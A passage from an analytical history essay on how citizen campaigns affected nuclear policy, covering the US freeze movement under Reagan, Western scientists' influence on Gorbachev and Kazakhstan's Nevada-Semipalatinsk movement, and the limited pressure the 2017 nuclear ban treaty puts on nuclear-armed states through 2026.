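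Churches were a more serious problem, because opponents could not easily portray them as communist. In November 1982 the Catholic bishops debated a letter that rejected the idea of a winnable nuclear war. The next month, an unsigned memo circulated in the White House that proposed using abortion to divide the bishops, since many of them disagreed about which issue should come first. Republicans had lost about 7 per cent of the Catholic vote in the midterms. Reagan also tried to win over evangelicals, who favoured a freeze by about three to one. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in a speech to an evangelical convention, and said he would agree to a freeze if it could also freeze Soviet ambitions.

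These records are good evidence that the administration took the campaign seriously, but weaker evidence that the campaign changed nuclear policy. Peterson interprets them as evidence that the White House was worried about re-election. McFarlane later told Wittner that he had worried about both the 1984 election and congressional support for new weapons. His concern about Congress was reasonable, because the next big dispute was over funding for a missile.

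### The MX missile

The MX was a land-based missile with ten warheads that could each hit a different target. Jimmy Carter had planned to move 200 of them among thousands of shelters in Utah and Nevada, so that the Soviet Union would not know which shelters to attack. Reagan dropped that scheme in 1981 and cut the planned number to 100, but he still had no convincing plan for where to put them. In November 1982 he proposed placing them close together in Wyoming, on the theory that the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy those arriving behind them.

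On 7 December 1982 the House voted 245 to 176 against funding production of the MX missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, claimed that no modern president had previously lost a vote on funding for a major weapon. They credited the freeze movement, but noted that Congress had only held up the money. The vote came a month after the freeze referendums, when members knew how popular the freeze was. But most of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also opposed the plan to base the missiles in Wyoming, so a member of Congress could vote against it without opposing the arms build-up.

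Reagan responded by appointing a bipartisan commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general who had been Gerald Ford's national security adviser. In April 1983 the commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, developing a smaller missile with one warhead, and pursuing arms control. A single-warhead missile is a less tempting target because an attacker has to use at least one warhead to destroy just one warhead. The package gave moderate Democrats a reason to vote for the MX, because they could say it would also lead to a safer force and more serious negotiations.

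On 24 May 1983, less than three weeks after passing the freeze resolution with 278 votes, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX missile. The two majorities add up to 517 in a chamber of 435, so at least 82 members must have voted for both. Maar takes the MX vote as proof that congressional support for the freeze was mostly rhetorical.

In return for their votes, the moderates got a change in the American position in the START talks. Several senators promoted a "build-down", under which each side would retire two old warheads for every new one it deployed, and by October the American position included a version of it. The freeze campaign had made it useful for politicians to have an arms control plan, and some chose one that allowed new weapons.

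The United States planned to deploy 200 MX missiles but deployed only 50. Wittner and Cortright credit grassroots opposition for the reduction, and Cortright describes a five-year lobbying campaign that ran alongside the freeze. That campaign deserves some credit, especially for the last reduction, which Congress imposed in 1985. But the planned number had already fallen to 100 before the freeze became a national issue, and the failure to find a safe place for the missiles gave Congress a military reason to limit them.

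### *The Day After* and the speech of January 1984

Relations with Moscow got worse in the autumn of 1983. The Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, and the first American missiles arrived in Western Europe in November. That month NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, which rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials apparently feared it was cover for a real attack, although historians disagree about how serious the scare was.

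On 20 November 1983, ABC television broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Lawrence, Kansas. Nearly 100 million people watched it. White House staff had drawn up a list of 26 possible responses. David Gergen, the communications director, wrote that Reagan should not dispute the horror of nuclear war, but should argue that supporting his policies was the way to prevent it. The secretary of state, George Shultz, made that case in an interview straight after the broadcast.

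Reagan had already seen the film. He wrote in his diary in October that it was "powerfully done" and had left him "greatly depressed". The entry is unusually good evidence of his reaction because he was not writing to impress an audience. But he drew a different lesson from the one the freeze campaign wanted, writing that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent and to see there is never a nuclear war". That view was compatible with both new missiles and negotiations. On 12 June 1982, the day of the New York rally, he did not mention the rally in his diary and wrote only that he had watched "the world's worst movie".

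In a televised speech on 16 January 1984, Reagan called for dialogue and compromise with Moscow, ten months after calling the Soviet Union an evil empire. He imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and talking about their children and jobs instead of their governments. The speech bewildered one member of staff, who asked crudely who had written it.

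### What changed Reagan's position

Wittner, Maar and Cortright argue that the freeze campaign pushed Reagan away from talk of winning a nuclear war and towards arms control. Their best evidence is that he softened his language in April 1982, five weeks after the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, while his staff were discussing how to defuse the movement. The Soviet Union had done nothing that gave him an obvious reason to do so. The campaign is also a likely reason that the START talks opened that June and that Congress was willing to resist him over the MX missile.

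Ambassador James Goodby, replying to Wittner, called Reagan the most anti-nuclear president since the bomb appeared (Wilson Center). The historian Paul Lettow makes this case at length in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005). In 1945, as an actor, Reagan belonged to a group that wanted international control of atomic energy and an end to atomic weapons, and Lettow argues that Reagan still held that hope as president.

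Reagan's beliefs explain some decisions that protest cannot. The freeze campaign never asked for a missile shield, and it wanted to halt the arms buildup, whereas Reagan preferred deep cuts. In the autumn of 1983 he told Shultz that if things got "hotter and hotter" and arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Wittner treats this remark as a response to pressure. The remark supports Lettow's emphasis on Reagan's beliefs at least as well, because a president who only wanted to quieten protesters could have offered much less, and the idea horrified Shultz and other officials.

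Lettow's explanation would fit almost any policy. Reagan believed that building more weapons would make the Soviet Union agree to reductions, so the build-up and the talks both look like steps towards abolition. His convictions don't explain why he began stressing in the spring of 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won, or why he offered talks that June after showing little hurry in 1981. But Maar overstates the change when he describes Reagan's call in 1985 for the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons as a stunning reversal. Reagan had hoped for abolition for 40 years, though the public would have seen little sign of it in his early policies.

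In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer argues that four events in the autumn of 1983 made Reagan fear an accidental war: the downing of the Korean airliner, *The Day After*, a briefing on American war plans and Able Archer. This explains the January 1984 speech better than the freeze does, because the Senate had just rejected the freeze and Reagan was under less pressure to adopt it. Fischer also shows that his approach changed more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. But the events of that autumn can't explain the START announcement or the new language of 1982, which came earlier. Their influence also wasn't entirely separate from the movement's, since the film and the campaign drew on the same public fear. The speech also came at the start of an election year, when advisers would have wanted Reagan to sound less alarming.

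Peterson accepts that the freeze was a serious political problem in 1982 and 1983, but argues that it had lost its force before Reagan's re-election and did not influence policy in his second term. This is a good objection to crediting American protesters directly with the INF Treaty of 1987. Cortright replies that SANE's membership kept growing after 1984 and that activists later helped to persuade Congress to cut off money for nuclear tests. But those gains came through Congress and do not show that the White House still feared the movement. Peterson's account does allow for one lasting effect, because he thinks the freeze helped to produce Reagan's missile defence plan, which outlived the campaign.

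### Why the campaign declined

On 23 March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence. He hoped it would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" (*The Star Wars Speech*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004). Edward Teller, the physicist who had fought the test ban, had written to Reagan in July 1982 that the technology would be a uniquely effective answer to the freeze. A conservative writer at the Heritage Foundation made a similar prediction about a proposed space-based defence.

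Lettow's account explains why Reagan liked the idea of SDI, and the freeze campaign helps explain why he and his allies saw it as politically useful. Until then, he had been asking frightened people to accept more weapons. SDI let him offer them protection, and the freeze began to look less hopeful because it would only have left the existing weapons in place. Nobody knew whether such a defence would work, but that uncertainty had little effect on the politics in 1983.

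Opponents in Congress delayed the freeze resolution and amended it until, according to the National Academies, some of its provisions contradicted others. One provision would have ended the freeze if the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on arms reductions within a set time. Both supporters and opponents claimed victory when the resolution passed. Members of Congress could vote for it with almost no political risk, and the campaign no longer had a simple demand by which voters could judge their representatives.

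Activists tried to correct this in December 1983 by deciding to press Congress to stop funding tests of warheads and new missiles, provided the Soviet Union stopped its own tests. This was a much better test of commitment, because nobody could vote for both this and the MX, but it also reduced support in Congress. The campaign also had weaknesses outside Washington. In California it had spent about $2 million on advertising for the referendum, and one activist complained that the money had not built local groups able to produce a hundred letters at short notice.

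News coverage of the movement fell sharply after 1983. Meyer's theory that protest fades when a government appears to respond explains part of the decline. But the Soviet delegations had left Geneva at the end of 1983, so no talks were under way for most of 1984, and Reagan could say that he wanted to negotiate and that Moscow was refusing. The shooting down of the airliner had also made Americans less willing to trust Soviet promises.

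The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and their candidate, Walter Mondale, supported it but did not make arms control the main issue of the election. Reagan had also softened his tone since 1981. In September he told the United Nations that the superpowers should approach each other for the sake of world peace. He won 49 of the 50 states. Kehler thought that voters had re-elected a very different Reagan from the one they chose in 1980, one who now promised moderation and negotiations.

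Maar and Cortright disagree about how much damage the 1984 election did. Maar calls the damage irreparable, while Cortright thinks the freeze campaign lost momentum but the wider movement stayed strong. Reagan's victory was not a vote against the freeze. Many people could support both him and the freeze, as in western Massachusetts in 1980, and by 1984 he had made that easier. When the freeze campaign merged with SANE in 1987, the year of the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had still not negotiated a freeze.

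## Citizen influence on Soviet nuclear policy, 1985 to 1991

The American freeze campaign was past its peak when Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, but people in Moscow had noticed it. Frank von Hippel, by then chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, thinks Soviet officials had believed that the military-industrial complex ran the United States. Gorbachev's advisers saw the freeze as an opposing force that might make negotiation possible, according to *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019).

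Soviet leaders faced no competitive election, and the authorities harassed and imprisoned people who set up independent disarmament groups. Anyone who wanted to influence the leadership had to find somebody it already listened to, as foreign scientists and physicians did between 1985 and 1987. From 1989, after Gorbachev's reforms made protest less dangerous, people in Kazakhstan campaigned openly against the nuclear test site in their republic.

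### People with access

Two cardiologists, the American Bernard Lown and the Russian Yevgeny Chazov, led International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which by Wittner's account had affiliates in 41 countries representing 135,000 doctors. Chazov was also a Soviet deputy health minister, and the group could work in the Soviet Union because the state approved of him. When the group won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, Moscow celebrated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nobel Peace Prize Won by Anti-War Physicians*. Ten years earlier, the Soviet government had refused to let Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who had become a dissident, collect the same prize.

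The central figure among the scientists was Yevgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He had been meeting American weapons experts since the early 1980s, and after Reagan announced his missile defence plan in 1983, he set up a committee of Soviet scientists to work with them. In December 1984 he accompanied Gorbachev on a trip to Britain, and afterwards he became a close adviser. The Americans were mostly lucky that one of their contacts rose to this position. Von Hippel recalls that he and his colleagues hoped the Soviet scientists they talked to were influential but did not know whether they were.

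### The moratorium and the seismic stations

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He said the halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined it. Reagan's officials replied that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and might be cheating.

Gorbachev repeatedly extended the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* records that in March 1986 he promised to continue it until the next American test, which came on 10 April. The Soviet news agency announced the next day that the moratorium was over. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, he extended the moratorium to August and later to the end of the year.

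Soviet public opinion doesn't explain Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests. He admitted that citizens had written to him in "the tone of alarm" because they thought it might endanger the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. He instead highlighted messages of support from groups in the United States and other NATO countries. A US government assessment in the Reagan Library concluded that he thought the political benefits outweighed any military risk. Western campaigners were useful to him because they could press their own governments to stop testing, so his praise for them is weak evidence that they had persuaded him to stop.

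The evidence is better for what happened next, which began with the problem of cheating on a test ban. American opponents of a ban claimed that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion in a huge cavern or wait for an earthquake to hide one. Seismologists had made progress with the earthquake problem. Most of an earthquake's signal is at low frequencies, so filtering those out can reveal a small explosion. A station in Norway had detected a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan this way in 1979. Instruments close to the test site would give better data, but the Soviet government would have to let foreigners install them.

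In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a credible outside group might verify the moratorium. Von Hippel found three candidates. An international association of parliamentarians could not take part unless the United States joined the moratorium, and the Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey participate. The third was the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, where the physicist Thomas Cochran was already working on a similar plan. In May 1986 Velikhov signed an agreement with the council for seismic stations around the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and the American one in Nevada. The council raised $1 million from foundations. Its seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July, according to von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end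 the Cold War nuclear arms race*.

The American scientists arrived before the Soviet leadership had approved the project. Several members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, opposed it at a meeting. Some objected that Soviet scientists had no access to Nevada in return, and the defence ministry called the stations treason. Von Hippel heard from Velikhov that Gorbachev then suggested giving up and Velikhov answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." Velikhov gave Metta Spencer a less dramatic account in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*. He said that Gorbachev made no final decision but gave him "more or less freedom", and he carried on.

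In both versions, the Politburo hesitated while the equipment was already in place. Foreign citizens clearly helped to change Soviet policy here. The proposal came from a few identifiable people, powerful officials resisted it, and neither a weak economy nor the accident at Chernobyl gave Gorbachev a reason to want American seismometers in Kazakhstan. The main weakness of this evidence is that all these witnesses took part in the project and are proud of it.

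The stations also affected American politics. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Soviet seismologists did not reach Nevada until 1988, after Velikhov had written to Reagan. They found that the softer ground there absorbed much more of a seismic signal than the hard rock at Semipalatinsk. Velikhov thought this explained why American analysts had believed that Soviet tests exceeded the agreed limit of 150 kilotons.

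By then the moratorium was over. Reagan never joined it, and Gorbachev let testing resume in February 1987. The Americans in Kazakhstan shut down their equipment when they learned that a test was coming, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*.

### Separating the Euromissiles from missile defence

In October 1986 Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik and offered very large cuts in nuclear weapons as a single package, in return for limits on Reagan's missile defence programme. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement on the missiles in Europe, although they had been close to one.

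American scientists wanted Gorbachev to stop making arms cuts conditional on limits to the US missile defence plan. In February 1987 von Hippel and his colleague Jeremy Stone visited Sakharov, who had just returned to Moscow from internal exile. Stone argued that the Soviet Union should ignore the plan and accept deep cuts, and Sakharov said he already intended to recommend that. The KGB had bugged Sakharov's flat, and its chief sent Gorbachev a transcript. Someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined parts of it, though mostly facts about the balance of forces. A few days later Sakharov made the same argument publicly at an international forum that Velikhov had organised.

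On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies, advised him in a memorandum to negotiate each issue separately. Gorbachev had agreed by March, according to the National Security Archive (2005), and he signed the treaty eliminating the Euromissiles that December.

Gorbachev was hearing the same advice from people unconnected to the peace movement, so the scientists may have been less decisive than the timing suggests. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) includes a record of visiting Americans, among them Henry Kissinger, telling Soviet officials that the package would block any progress. The historian Vladislav Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* also describes an older argument inside the Soviet government, with one camp in 1985 that wanted to concentrate on missiles and another that put missile defence first. In March 1986 Gorbachev suggested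 to the Politburo that they might "just stop being afraid" of Reagan's programme. Velikhov said he had not urged Gorbachev to ignore it, because too many ministers believed that the Americans would build it.

Sakharov and his visitors therefore probably strengthened one side of an existing argument. Soviet advisers sometimes used foreigners for this purpose. When von Hippel was on his way to address Gorbachev in the Kremlin, the Soviet analyst Andrei Kokoshin rode with him, urged him to say more about defensive military strategies, and helped him write the sentences.

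### Evangelista's argument

In *The paradox of state strength*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista (1995) argues that foreign activists had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy in the 1980s, particularly on nuclear testing and missile defence, even though the Soviet Union should have been one of the hardest countries for them to influence. In his account, a centralised state gives outsiders very few ways to reach policymakers, but a leader who accepts an idea can quickly make it policy because legislatures, courts and rival parties can't stop him. In a more open political system, almost anyone can join the policy debate, but winning it takes a coalition.

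Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing about five months after taking office. In the United States, the House voted for a halt in 1986, but one did not pass the Senate and become law until 1992. The American halt was harder to undo than Gorbachev's moratorium, which he could end as easily as he had started it.

The seismic stations fit the theory less well. Gorbachev felt he had to consult the Politburo, and its members might have stopped the project if Velikhov had waited for permission. A Soviet leader still had to deal with colleagues and generals, so individual decisions could be less centralised than the system as a whole.

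Evangelista also argues that, after 1989, reform left activists freer to promote their ideas but less able to get them adopted. Velikhov's career partly supports this. He entered the new Soviet parliament hoping to reform the army, but party officials responsible for the military controlled the relevant committee, and he achieved little. The campaign in Kazakhstan fits the argument less well, because it began in 1989 and succeeded. But it depended mainly on local people, not on foreigners with access to the leader.

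### Nevada-Semipalatinsk

The Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons near Semipalatinsk since 1949. The tests released radioactive gas even after they moved underground, according to Meduza's *Long live the test ban* (2024). Gas escaped again on 12 and 17 February 1989, and Geiger counters detected it at Chagan, a military settlement. The news reached Olzhas Suleimenov, a famous Kazakh poet and member of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament.

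On 26 February Suleimenov read a statement against testing on Kazakh television and invited people to a meeting at the Writers' Union in Alma-Ata, then the capital. The meeting two days later founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, named after the American and Soviet test sites. By the movement's own count, more than a million people signed its petition in March, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *'Nevada-Semipalatinsk' Antinuclear Movement (Kazakhstan, USSR), Chronology of the Movement 1989-1990* (1990). Kazakhstan had about 16 million people.

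The army waited nearly five months before testing again on 8 July, and invited the movement and the press to watch. It carried out further tests on 2 September and 4 October. Coal miners in Karaganda then threatened to strike, which put economic pressure on the government because it needed the coal. After another test on 19 October, large crowds demonstrated in Karaganda and Pavlodar. On 23 October Suleimenov took the movement's demands to the Supreme Soviet, where the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, supported him. In November Kazakhstan's parliament voted unanimously to ask Moscow to decide whether to close the site.

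The last nuclear test at Semipalatinsk took place on 19 October 1989. A speaker quoted in Vlast's *Kazakhstan marks 36 years since the last nuclear test at the Polygon* credits the movement with stopping 11 of the 18 explosions planned for 1989. The speaker is a supporter, and some of the cancelled tests might have been delayed for technical reasons, but the pattern of explosions in the movement's chronology makes it plausible that a substantial number were cancelled.

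The Semipalatinsk test site closed officially on 29 August 1991, the 42nd anniversary of the first Soviet test. Bowdoin College's *Nevada-Semipalatinsk* (2023) treats the closure as the culmination of the campaign. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, signed the decree eight days after a coup in Moscow failed, when the central government could hardly have overruled him. The collapse of Soviet power therefore explains the timing of the closure better than it explains the end of testing, which came almost two years earlier, when Moscow still controlled the army and the site.

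Even in 1989, public pressure depended on political reform. People had lived with the tests for 40 years, and gas had escaped before. But under Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, or openness, a poet could denounce a military programme on television, and the authorities did not arrest the people who came to his meeting. Moscow could also test elsewhere, and it conducted one more test in October 1990 on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Like the American suburbs that resisted missile bases, Kazakhstan found it easier to get rid of a site than to end a programme.

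### Gorbachev's motives

Wittner calls Gorbachev a convert to the disarmament movement and quotes him as saying that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of physicians, scientists and antiwar groups. Zubok accepts that the movement influenced Gorbachev but thinks Gorbachev's personality and reform plans mattered at least as much.

Some of Gorbachev's convictions seem to have been his own. He had little experience of nuclear weapons before 1985, and they appalled him. In a simulated attack he refused to order retaliation, saying he would not press the button "even for training purposes". He also said he had read about nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, so scientists had helped shape even this personal reaction. But his most radical proposal, the January 1986 plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000, came from the chief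 of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, and a senior diplomat. According to its publisher's summary, Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade* treats Gorbachev and Reagan as abolitionists in their own right, but credits activists with helping to move arms control from limiting arsenals to reducing them.

Economic strain gave Gorbachev a strong reason to end the arms race. Before Reykjavik he told colleagues that another round would put unbelievable pressure on the economy, "because we are at the limit of our capabilities". Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars have built dozens of complex models of how ideas influenced Soviet policy but paid much less attention to economic constraints. Their criticism has merit, especially since many accounts of the scientists' influence come from the scientists themselves. But a weak economy could have led to many different policies, including harder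 bargaining over each missile. Missile defence was also a smaller burden than people often suppose, since Soviet designers estimated that countermeasures would cost about a tenth as much as the American system.

Chernobyl helps to explain why Gorbachev revived the moratorium in the spring of 1986 and why Soviet newspapers began to discuss nuclear dangers openly, but it came too late to explain the original moratorium or the abolition plan. Shevardnadze said the accident "tore the blindfold from our eyes". It probably also made people in Kazakhstan more willing to believe Suleimenov.

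Gorbachev would probably have sought large arms reductions without encouragement from foreign activists, but they had more influence on how he pursued those reductions. They gave him a practical way to show that the Soviet Union was not testing nuclear weapons, and some reason to think that Western voters would reward concessions.

### Authoritarian states that are not liberalising

Expert contacts had produced results before Gorbachev took power. In March 1983 Velikhov discussed a ban on space weapons with American physicists in Washington, then took the idea to Akhromeyev. That August the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, announced a moratorium on testing anti-satellite weapons, and by Velikhov's account the US Congress later cut off funding for them. Andropov was not opening up the political system, and Sakharov was still in exile. This is some evidence that foreign experts can influence a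 closed government when they talk to people it trusts.

Andropov's moratorium is a closer comparison for China and Russia today than the movement in Kazakhstan, because mass protest required freedoms that neither country now gives opponents of its nuclear programme. But even the moratorium depended on the government letting its scientists meet foreigners, which it could stop at any time. More freedom to speak would not necessarily produce pressure for restraint, since the alarmed letters Gorbachev received in 1986 came from people who thought he was being too trusting.

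## The nuclear ban treaty and the weak pressure on nuclear-armed states today

International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, the group that Bernard Lown and Yevgeny Chazov led in the 1980s, launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in 2007. ICAN started with governments that had no nuclear weapons, whereas most Cold War campaigns had put pressure on a government that had them or an ally that was about to host them. In 2017, 122 governments adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

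### A treaty without the nuclear powers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 already gave diplomats a forum for disarmament. It recognises the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain as nuclear-weapon states, forbids its other members to acquire the weapons, and commits its members to pursue disarmament. Members review progress every five years and try to agree a final document by consensus, so one government can block it even if campaigners have persuaded a hundred others. Russia blocked the 2022 document over references to the nuclear power plant it occupies at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, according to The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026).

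Norway, Mexico and Austria tried a different approach by holding conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people. The conferences, held in Oslo in March 2013, the Mexican state of Nayarit in February 2014 and Vienna that December, concluded that doctors and relief agencies could not cope with such an explosion. Countries without nuclear weapons, which have little standing in arguments about deterrence, could claim an interest in fallout. ICAN brought in campaigners and survivors and lobbied the delegations for a ban. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to open negotiations on a ban. The negotiators could adopt a text by vote, so no country had a veto.

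The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons passed on 7 July 2017 with 122 votes in favour, one against and one abstention. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies stayed away. Members promise not to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They must also help people harmed by nuclear use or testing, and clean up contaminated land. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, the treaty also forbids deploying nuclear weapons on a member's territory, so Germany could not join and keep the American warheads stored there.

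The treaty took effect on 22 January 2021, after 50 countries had ratified it. By the end of November 2026 it had 75 full members, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together, these make up more than half the world's countries, but the treaty had only two more full members than in February 2025.

ICAN got almost exactly the treaty it had asked for, which few Cold War campaigns could claim. However, the governments that led the negotiations already wanted a similar treaty. South Africa, for example, built nuclear weapons under apartheid and then destroyed them, and its foreign minister told reporters that its policy since then had rested on humanitarian grounds (Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026)). ICAN's role was closer to that of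 the groups Knopf describes, which quietly support sympathetic officials, than to that of the marchers in Bonn. The treaty is good evidence that citizens can help willing governments to organise, but it doesn't show that they can change the policies of unwilling governments.

The treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, with South Africa in the chair. None of the nine nuclear-armed states planned to attend, even as an observer, according to Kommersant's *Чего с них ДЗЯть-то* (2026). Members hoped to agree on a joint declaration and set up a trust fund for victims of nuclear testing. Kazakhstan had proposed the fund because of past nuclear testing at Semipalatinsk, but it was unclear who would pay for it. Delegates were still meeting on the morning of 4 December, the last day, according to ICAN. That spring's NPT review had ended without agreement for the third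 time in a row. A declaration on the ban treaty would be easier to reach, since every participating state had already given up nuclear weapons or never had them.

### Stigma and the objection to it

ICAN expected a ban to make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier treaties had done for chemical weapons and landmines, even if the United States and Russia did not sign it right away. A bank that refused to finance landmines would have to explain why it financed nuclear warheads. Members of parliament in countries allied with the United States would ask why their country relied on a weapon that most governments had outlawed, and some allies might eventually have the American bombs on their territory removed.

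At their March 2025 meeting, the treaty's members declared that nuclear deterrence depends on a nuclear risk that threatens everyone's survival. MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025) calls this the strongest condemnation of deterrence that any multinational forum has issued. Italy, which the campaign hopes to influence, did not even send an observer to the meeting.

Investors provide some evidence for the theory. In January 2018, six months after the vote on the treaty, the Dutch civil servants' pension fund ABP said it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons. But Norway's state oil fund had begun excluding such companies more than ten years earlier, when there was no ban treaty. Divestment also probably has little effect on the weapons themselves, because governments keep paying the manufacturers regardless of who owns the shares.

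The Netherlands is a better test, because its government was unwilling. About 45,000 people signed a petition for a national ban on nuclear weapons, parliament debated it in 2016, and its members then pressed the government to attend the UN negotiations. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend, and it cast the only vote against the treaty. The pressure got the government to attend but did not change its position, much as Knopf found in American arms control.

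The German coalition that took office in 2021 sent observers to two meetings of the treaty's members. It included the Greens, who had grown partly out of the missile protests of the 1980s. In November 2026 ICAN and 37 other groups asked the foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, to send observers to the review conference too. Presse Augsburg's *Deutschland nimmt nicht an Atomwaffenverbotskonferenz teil* reports that the government declined. The foreign ministry said that the treaty conflicted with German security interests and NATO obligations, and that Russia's war against Ukraine showed that nuclear deterrence was indispensable.

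Debate in some allied countries is now moving the other way. European NATO members have discussed French nuclear protection and even building their own nuclear weapons. Japanese politicians are considering changes to the country's three principles of not possessing, producing or admitting nuclear weapons. An official of the Japanese survivors' organisation told reporters at the review conference that changing the principles would mean permitting nuclear war, according to Jiji Press' *「今が瀬戸際」被団協が演説*.

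The main objection to the stigma theory is that no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty or cut its forces because of it. The treaty's scientific advisers put the world total at about 12,200 warheads at the end of 2026. Kommersant reports that they expect practically every arsenal except Israel's to grow, or consider it possible. When the treaty took effect, the Russian foreign ministry called it a mistaken attempt to speed up disarmament artificially. Rejecting the treaty is one of the few positions Russia still shares with the United States, Britain and France.

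Those governments also argue that the ban treaty damages the NPT. This argument is less convincing, because an NPT review had already failed in 2015, two years before the ban treaty existed, and the 2026 review failed over Iran's nuclear programme.

ICAN's supporters can reply that stigma takes decades to work, which may be true but makes the theory hard to test. The landmine precedent has also become less encouraging since Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. If governments that accepted a ban can abandon it when they feel threatened, a ban that the nuclear powers never accepted is unlikely to restrain them soon.

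The campaign may have more influence on how governments treat the victims of past tests. In late 2026 the French National Assembly voted to expand support for people affected by French tests in Algeria and Polynesia. However, survivors had long run their own campaign, and the vote does not change France's nuclear forces.

### What people in these countries think

Stigma can work through voters only if they are at least uneasy about the weapons. In January 2023 British Pugwash, an arms control group, commissioned the polling company Savanta to survey British adults about nuclear weapons. The poll found that 40 per cent supported Britain having them. It also found significant support, including among people who wanted to keep the weapons, for promising never to use them first, spending less on replacing them and engaging with the ban treaty. Opinion may have changed since then. Crilley's *Framing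 the Bomb* draws on later British polling and argues that public understanding of nuclear weapons can change because it depends partly on how the media and politicians present them.

Politicians may not share their voters' views on nuclear weapons. *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons* (2022) compared the views of a representative sample of German citizens with those of members of parliament on nuclear sharing, the NATO arrangement under which German aircraft would deliver American bombs in a war. The two groups differed importantly on questions that included the use of nuclear weapons, American protection of allies, withdrawal of the bombs and whether worldwide disarmament is feasible.

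The article appeared in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so its surveys almost certainly predate the war. In a June 2022 poll for the German broadcaster ARD, just over half of Germans wanted the American bombs to stay, a sharp change from earlier polls. German ministers who keep the bombs may therefore be closer to public opinion now than before the war.

Support for the ban treaty can also weaken once people hear the case against it. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons ran a survey experiment in which arguments US officials had made against the treaty reduced Americans' support for joining it. This fits elite-cue theory and suggests that a favourable poll is a poor guide to how people would respond if a president campaigned against the treaty. But a survey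 experiment can't show how long the effect lasts or how it would hold up against months of argument from the treaty's supporters.

### Quiet streets after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972. In October 2025, President Donald Trump said he was ordering the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries. In April 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that testing was "back on the table". All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their weapons.

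The nuclear protests of 2026 were small, even though Meyer lists the collapse of arms talks among the events that can set off mass protest. In September, members of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) put up a 20-foot inflatable mushroom cloud in Liverpool and lay down beneath it (McCarrick, 2026, *Mushroom cloud rises over Liverpool as protesters call on Burnham*). In late October, about 2,000 people marched in London against military spending, some with banners saying that the country needed nurses more than nuclear warheads. That figure warrants some caution because it comes from a report by BelTA, a Belarusian state agency, that was based on a Russian one (*В Лондоне прошел марш против милитаризации Великобритании*, 2026).

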